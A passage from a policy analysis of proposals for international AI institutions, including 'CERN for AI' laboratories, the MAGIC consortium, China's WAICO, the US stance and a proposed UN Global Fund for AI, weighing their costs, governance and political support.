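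The report listed developments that could justify starting such talks: the prospect of AI systems nobody can control or contain, the use of systems nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". It also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. But the report gives no test for when any of these developments has occurred, and CERN-like commitments would take years to negotiate, so a government that waited for clear signs would probably act too late.

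### What safety researchers want from a laboratory

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two institutions that the "CERN for AI" slogan tends to conflate. Its authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Ho and colleagues propose a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would obtain or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that companies serve badly. It might not need a laboratory, because it could buy access from existing developers, much as Gavi negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies. More speculatively, they suggest that it could offer membership as a reward to countries that agree to regulate AI strictly or limit its military uses, and that its own models could find security flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers do.

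The "AI Safety Project" is the proposed institution modeled on CERN. It would give leading researchers large amounts of compute, skilled engineers and access to companies' models, and its only task would be to make advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Companies may spend too little on such work because everyone benefits from the results, including their competitors. This is a standard argument for public funding, and it applies even if the laboratory doesn't own the world's largest computer.

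Ho and colleagues see difficulties with both. The Collaborative would have to spread useful AI without spreading dangerous AI, but the same general-purpose model may be both. A system that can find and repair weaknesses in a power grid could also help someone attack it. Ho and colleagues suggest the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, which would be awkward for a UN body with nearly universal membership. They also doubt that access alone would do much for poor countries that lack infrastructure and training.

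The main obstacle for the Safety Project is access to the models. Visiting researchers could copy a model's weights (its trained parameters), use its answers to build an imitation, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it, so a company has good commercial reasons to refuse. Ho and colleagues point out that not all research needs the same access. Outsiders can develop tests for dangerous behaviour through an ordinary online connection. Studying a model's internal workings does require the weights, but an older and less sensitive model may be enough. This compromise seems workable for much of the research, though a laboratory limited to older models would miss any problem that first appears in new ones.

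A Safety Project could also do harm by hiring safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier systems, where they can see problems early and perhaps prevent them. To reduce this risk, Ho and colleagues propose joint appointments. CERN's experience is somewhat encouraging, since most of its users keep their jobs at home, but those jobs are at universities that want them to publish. An AI company would need to be sure that an employee who spent half the week at an international laboratory did not share its secrets there.

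### One laboratory for the most advanced AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went much further in their 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, or MAGIC. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would fund it jointly, guard it closely, share the benefits, and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development. Companies could still build narrower systems.

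The case for a single site is that, as Sastry and colleagues note, concentrating development could make it easier to keep safe if each additional developer brings large risks of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that every developer has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With five developers, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single developer. A single laboratory could also stop work when a member raised a serious concern, without being overtaken by a competitor.

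But the calculation assumes that the joint laboratory is no more dangerous than each company it replaces. Sastry and colleagues mention the counterargument that several developers can try different approaches to safety and share what works. If a single laboratory chose a bad approach, it would have no other developers to learn from.

They also warn that a CERN for AI could be among "the most radical expansions of the power of international organizations" in history. At worst, an oppressive government could take control of the only advanced AI in the world. Supporters reply that a few companies already make decisions that affect everyone, and that an institution answerable to democratic governments from every region would have a better claim to make them. This is a good reply on legitimacy, but it depends on voting rules, inspections and veto rights that nobody has worked out. Sastry and colleagues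 found no widespread agreement on how to govern such a body.

They do describe ways to share the laboratory's products without giving up control. Customers in member countries could use the models over the internet while the weights stayed at the laboratory. Licensed companies or agencies could hold copies of the weights if they could protect them from theft, which would be extremely difficult. The laboratory might publish a model's weights once better models existed and the risks looked low.

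MAGIC's biggest weakness is the moratorium. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis chose not to address whether governments would accept one. Without it, MAGIC would be one more frontier developer, probably slower than the rest, and the argument that it would reduce the number of developers would no longer apply. If the moratorium were effective, much of the safety benefit would come from the moratorium, and the laboratory would be a way of making it acceptable.

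### Does the comparison with CERN hold?

European countries share a collider because none of them wants to pay for it alone and no company would build one. AI is different because companies are already building the hardware. The hardware in xAI's Colossus cost about as much as six years of CERN's budget. At the May 2026 rate, the world's capital spending on AI equals one year of that budget about every ten hours. CERN itself formed a partnership with the French developer Mistral in October 2026 to build models together, according to Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*.

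The best argument for a joint laboratory is that companies' machines are of little use to people who cannot get time on them. Finland or the Netherlands could not match xAI's Colossus supercomputer alone, and neither could their universities. Pooling money therefore makes sense for public research, including safety research, which can produce valuable results with far fewer chips than a frontier developer owns. It makes less sense as a way to catch up with the leading companies, because the largest sites are growing so quickly that a laboratory that matched them one year would need more than three times as much compute to match them the next.

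**Openness.** CERN can publish nearly everything because its results, such as a new measurement of the Higgs boson, have no obvious military use and can't be sold. Frontier AI has both military and commercial value. The Centre for Future Generations lists security among the four most important features of its proposed laboratory, alongside scale, entrepreneurial leadership and sharing the benefits. A laboratory that guarded its model weights and vetted its staff would resemble a weapons laboratory more than CERN.

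A joint laboratory could still publish a lot. Ho and colleagues suggest that it release findings that help with safety, and license commercially valuable inventions to members at an affordable price. CERN gave away a valuable invention in 1993, when it put the World Wide Web's software in the public domain. Some safety findings would have to stay secret, such as details of how a model could help to make a weapon, but methods for testing and monitoring models would mostly be safe to share. Openness is therefore a problem mainly for the frontier version of the laboratory.

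The Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, and Swissinfo reports that CERN plans to replace it in the 2040s, after more than 30 years of use. AI chips fall behind within a few years. If the laboratory that the Brussels campaign wanted had to replace its $12 billion to $16 billion of chips every four or five years, the replacements would cost $2.4 billion to $4 billion a year, two to three times CERN's entire annual budget.

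International projects are also slow. The parties to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research to begin in 2034. If an AI laboratory took as long, the chips it was designed for would be out of production before it opened.

Short-lived chips make a joint laboratory more expensive to run, but they don't rule one out. A laboratory can avoid much of the extra expense by not buying the machines. EFAI will use public computing capacity, and others could rent. A laboratory that buys short-lived equipment would need funding every year, which is how CERN's members already pay.

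All of CERN's members gain from a discovery in physics, and none loses when the others learn of it. Countries that would share an AI laboratory, however, also compete over AI, in trade and in some cases militarily. Supporters answer that rivals have worked together before. Sastry and colleagues point out that CERN had cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967, that Russia and the United States share the International Space Station, and that ITER's seven parties include the United States, China and Russia. But Russia lost its observer status at CERN in 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine, and none of these projects produces anything that its members urgently want to keep from each other.

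Sastry and colleagues also describe how trust might grow if each country raised its investment in small steps, and only as long as the others did the same. As the sums grew, members would be less likely to be able to afford a secret project of similar size. This might work if governments paid for most AI development, but private companies do most of it, and do it openly. A government could pay its full share of the joint laboratory while encouraging its own companies to stay ahead.

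Countries can also choose partners whose interests already agree, as EFAI's seven founders have done. All are EU members, and according to Telecompaper the project is part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. This common purpose makes a working laboratory more likely. But it also means that the joint laboratory closest to opening is a way for one region to compete with others, and it leaves out the countries that the UN's network and fund are supposed to help.

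## Which governments want the UN as host, and why others object

Nearly every country already belongs to the UN, so it can't choose its partners as EFAI's founders could. Poorer countries like the UN as a host for this reason, while critics expect any institution with 193 members to be slow and vague.

Most governments accept the UN as a place to discuss AI, but the keenest supporters of having it also raise money and pay for compute are mostly the countries that would receive the help.

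### Support from developing countries

The G77, which has more than 130 members, has asked for practical help since the UN launched its annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025. Speaking for the group at the launch, Iraq wanted the dialogue to take meaningful steps on gaps in infrastructure, technical capacity and skills, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In January 2026 the group's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) welcomed the creation of the dialogue "within the United Nations". In April the group asked for travel support for delegates from developing countries, some of which can barely afford to take part at the UN. Most of the group's members have no seat in the G7 or the OECD, which helps explain the UN's appeal to them.

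In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, asked for more financing for AI infrastructure, including through the proposed Global Fund for AI.

Support in Africa is spread more widely. Kenya and the African Union both support the UN's capacity network, but African leaders have also announced their own fund, and at least 13 African countries have joined China's new organisation. African governments seem to want the UN as one of several sources of help, which is sensible when none of these sources has paid out much.

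India and Brazil could be contributors as well as recipients, because both have large AI programmes. India hosted the February 2026 summit, part of a series outside the UN, at which Guterres set his $3 billion target. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of "huge consensus" on the summit's declaration and hoped that more than 80 countries would endorse it, according to Common Dreams (2026). India has also supported the UN's work on AI capacity. At a regional summit in Tianjin in 2025, it joined a declaration that built on a General Assembly resolution on capacity and affirmed countries' "equal rights to develop and use" AI, according to ANI's *At Tianjing Summit, India other SCO member countries commit to collaborate* (2025). Brazil has an institution in the UN network and has also joined the Chinese organisation.

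Some richer countries also favour the UN as a forum. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called it "the legitimate and inclusive forum" for building consensus on AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, likewise says that the UN brings all countries together on formally equal terms, but adds that this makes it hard for them to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

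Equal standing matters a great deal when governments write rules for everyone, but less for a fund, because donors are unlikely to give much to a body in which recipients can outvote them. The better reason to involve the UN in a fund is that it already includes the poorest countries, many of which are left out of most alternatives.

### China's two tracks

China has supported capacity building at the UN more actively than any other leading AI power. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity building by consensus. The resolution linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty (Basu, 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*). China and Zambia also co-chair a "Group of Friends" of about 80 countries and UN bodies, which runs seminars and other events. In Geneva on 6 July 2026, China's ambassador, Jia Guide, urged governments to keep the UN as "the main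 channel", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

Ten days later, China and 28 other countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by August, including Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, but not India. By November the total was 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

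Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the agreement article by article. WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. It is supposed to match members that need something with members that can supply it, build capacity, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, and encourage joint research and open-source software. A council of member states will decide by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If all 38 countries ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 could then pass a decision.

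WAICO is legally independent of the UN. Its agreement commits it to promoting "convergence" with the UN process, and its council may admit other international organisations as observers, but neither provision gives the UN any control. Guterres attended the signing, which lent the organisation some legitimacy.

WAICO isn't operating yet. Its agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China was the first country to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (9 November 2026). Magliveras points out that WAICO could therefore start with only three members, which would be very few for a world organisation.

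Basu expects WAICO and a UN institution to work together on rules, with China using WAICO to build agreement among its partners and then coordinating their positions at the UN. Their work on capacity overlaps more. WAICO's matching service is similar to the one the UN network is supposed to provide, and eight of the 12 countries whose institutions signed the network's framework in Geneva have also joined WAICO. A training centre in Ethiopia could benefit from both. But China is the most obvious large donor among the UN's supporters, and it now has its own organisation to fund.

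WAICO has one financial advantage over the proposed UN fund, which would depend entirely on gifts. WAICO's members must pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, though the agreement does not set the amounts. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in which speakers described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. They thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

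American critics worry about dependence. Cronin argues in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* that Chinese models, training and infrastructure could tie developing countries to one supplier. Basu adds that a Chinese language model might censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever people use it. Open weights reduce the dependence on one supplier, but they don't remove behavior that the developer trained into the model. These risks are good reasons for poor countries to want a second source of help, and they also support having a fund that can buy from any supplier.

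WAICO also doesn't cover most of the poorest countries, so for now it is no substitute for an institution aimed at them. Only 11 of the 44 least developed countries were on SESEC's list. Haiti, Malawi and Chad, for example, were not, though they can apply to join.

### What the United States has refused and what it has offered

The Biden administration led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, and joined the consensus on China's resolution that July. But its support had limits, and in January 2025 it issued export rules that would have restricted sales of advanced chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration withdrew the rules.

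President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has since rejected global governance of AI in three prominent speeches. At the Security Council in September 2025, he said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In New Delhi in February 2026, he repeated the point and complained of an "atmosphere of fear" at forums such as the UN dialogue (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). At the Security Council again in September 2026, he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*).

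The third version is slightly milder, because it allows dialogue as long as it doesn't lead to rules. The United States also sent a White House adviser to speak at the Geneva dialogue in July 2026. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries against cyberattacks and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*. Romero and Patrick (2026), in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, find that the administration's treatment of international institutions in general is more mixed than its reputation suggests.

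All three of Kratsios's objections are to rules and central control. A voluntary fund would have no power to regulate American companies, so a government could agree with all three and still contribute. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, made a similar distinction when he replied in 2025 that regulation stays with "sovereign jurisdictions" while the UN provides platforms for cooperation.

Kratsios does accept much of the diagnosis behind the fund. In New Delhi he said that developing countries were falling behind and named two extra barriers they face, a lack of finance and a lack of technical skill. These are more or less the problems Guterres wants to address. The American answer is to help countries buy American technology:

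- The American AI Exports Program will sell packages of chips, models and services, and include partner countries' own AI companies in them.
- The Treasury is starting a fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI, and several US agencies have new financing programmes, according to White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).
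- A "Tech Prosperity Corps" within the Peace Corps will send technical volunteers to help public services use AI.

The World Bank fund would go through a multilateral institution, so Washington evidently doesn't object to every international channel for AI money. It has far more influence at the World Bank, where it is the largest shareholder, than in the General Assembly, where it has one vote. The White House announcement didn't give the fund's size or list the eligible countries, so it is hard to say how much of the need the fund could meet.

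The rest of the offer suits countries that can afford to import. Borrowers still have to repay export credit, and a country with unreliable power and no AI strategy is a poor candidate for a loan to buy chips. Relying on American supply is also politically risky. Tanner and colleagues report that many countries in Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with technology supply chains, want reassurance about access to American models after the US government delayed the release of an Anthropic model.

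Other governments are mostly avoiding a choice between the two powers. Kazakhstan, for example, has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, and one of its institutions belongs to the UN network.

### What happened when the G77 asked for more

The clearest test of support for a UN role came in December 2025, when the General Assembly completed its 20-year review (WSIS+20) of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development. The G77 wanted new financial mechanisms for digital infrastructure and skills, and stronger commitments on AI capacity and technology transfer. *WSIS+20* (2025), by the digital rights organisation GPD, and CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* describe what remained of these demands after the negotiations.

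| Subject | The G77's aim | Resistance | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | New mechanisms | The United States opposed them; the EU and others preferred to improve existing ones | An internal UN task force to study the gaps and report in 2027 |
| AI capacity | Stronger commitments | The EU and others wanted to keep to existing processes; some states feared duplication | A survey of UN training programmes, and a fellowship that covers government officials |
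| Technology transfer | Stronger commitments | The EU and others did not want the text to single out particular technologies | A call for transfer "on mutually agreed terms" |

The fellowship is a small but real gain, and it resembles part of what the Advisory Body recommended. The phrase about technology transfer allows any owner of technology to refuse. Five months earlier, member states had received Guterres's report on how to pay for AI capacity, and they responded by asking for another study.

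This episode is bad news for the Global Fund for AI. By opposing new financial mechanisms in a UN text, the United States came much closer to opposing the fund than Kratsios did in his speeches. This doesn't prove that Washington would try to block a fund that other countries paid for, because the WSIS+20 talks covered digital development in general and needed everyone's agreement. The fund could start without American money, but the European position may be the more serious problem, because Europeans would be among the most likely donors and they too preferred existing channels.

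### Is the work already being done?

Several organisations already do some of what a UN institution would do. ITU and UNESCO train officials, the World Bank lends for digital infrastructure, and the OECD publishes AI policy principles and data. In July 2026 ITU, Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce launched another body, the AI for Good Global Commission, with about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues report that its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

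The objection applies strongly to new training programmes. If UN agencies need a survey to find out what courses they already offer, they should probably wait for the results before adding more. A network could reduce duplication by directing people to existing courses. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one speaker had roughly this in mind when comparing the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's.

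The objection about duplication is weaker against the fund. The OECD does not pay for computing clusters in countries like Chad, and governments have to repay World Bank loans with money they may need more urgently for other things. No existing programme has enough grant money to bring all the least developed countries to a basic level of AI capacity. But this gap does not justify a new bureaucracy. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which Guterres took as his model, is an independent Swiss foundation, and the World Bank holds its money as trustee. An AI fund could use the same arrangement, with UN bodies helping to identify needs and the World Bank handling the accounts. That would address much of the European concern about duplication, and Washington might find it easier to tolerate.

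### How slow is the UN?

Measured from proposal to launch, the UN's recent record on AI is slow but not hopeless.

| Institution | Proposed | Launched | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN capacity network | September 2024 | July 2026 | 22 months |
| UN AI dialogue | September 2024 | September 2025; first full session July 2026 | 12 months; 22 to the full session |
| Global Fund for AI | September 2024 | Not by early December 2026 | 27 months so far |
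| WAICO | July 2025 | Signed July 2026; not yet operating in November | 12 months to signature |
| Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | April 2001 | January 2002 | 9 months |

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rose more than fivefold in the 22 months the network took to start, based on Josh You's estimate of 2.5-fold annual growth. An institution that moved at this pace could not regulate frontier AI or compete with the companies that build it. The delay does less damage to work on basic capacity, because a country that needed electricity, trained staff and local-language data in 2024 still needs them, and chips have become better value.

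The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is an encouraging comparison because it also began with a UN secretary-general's appeal. Kofi Annan called for it in April 2001, and the United States pledged $200 million the next month. Early money from a large donor seems to have mattered more than UN procedure. No government has publicly made a similar pledge for AI.

The UN is also short of money. In July 2026 member states acknowledged its "liquidity constraints", according to Global Issues' *Countries vow faster action on development financing in annual declaration* (2026). A fund could keep donations separate from the UN's regular budget, but the small office meant to coordinate the network would still need staff. Governments' next obvious opportunity to settle these questions is in May 2027, when the second Global Dialogue meets in New York and they review the Global Digital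 Compact.

### Does a fund need enforcement powers?

The UN can't make the United States or China obey rules on AI. Magliveras argues that the UN's current initiatives cannot produce binding law, and CSIS concluded that the American refusal greatly reduced the dialogue's relevance in the near term. These objections may be enough to defeat a proposal for a regulator. A fund needs much less power over the countries it helps, because it can stop paying a ministry that misses its targets, as the health fund does.

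Critics of global governance could reply that funding is a way to spread rules. The Advisory Body wanted the fund to pay for governance methods that countries could adopt, and Guterres counts a national AI strategy as part of the minimum capacity. A government that needed the money might copy whatever policies the fund's experts preferred. The concern is fair, but the fund could address much of it by paying for results and leaving legislation to each country.

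The lack of power matters more with donors, since any of them could stop contributing after an election or a bad year. WAICO's members will owe their annual contributions even if they later withdraw. A UN fund could get some of the same security from legally binding multi-year pledges, like those that back the vaccine bonds, but it would have to find donors willing to sign them.
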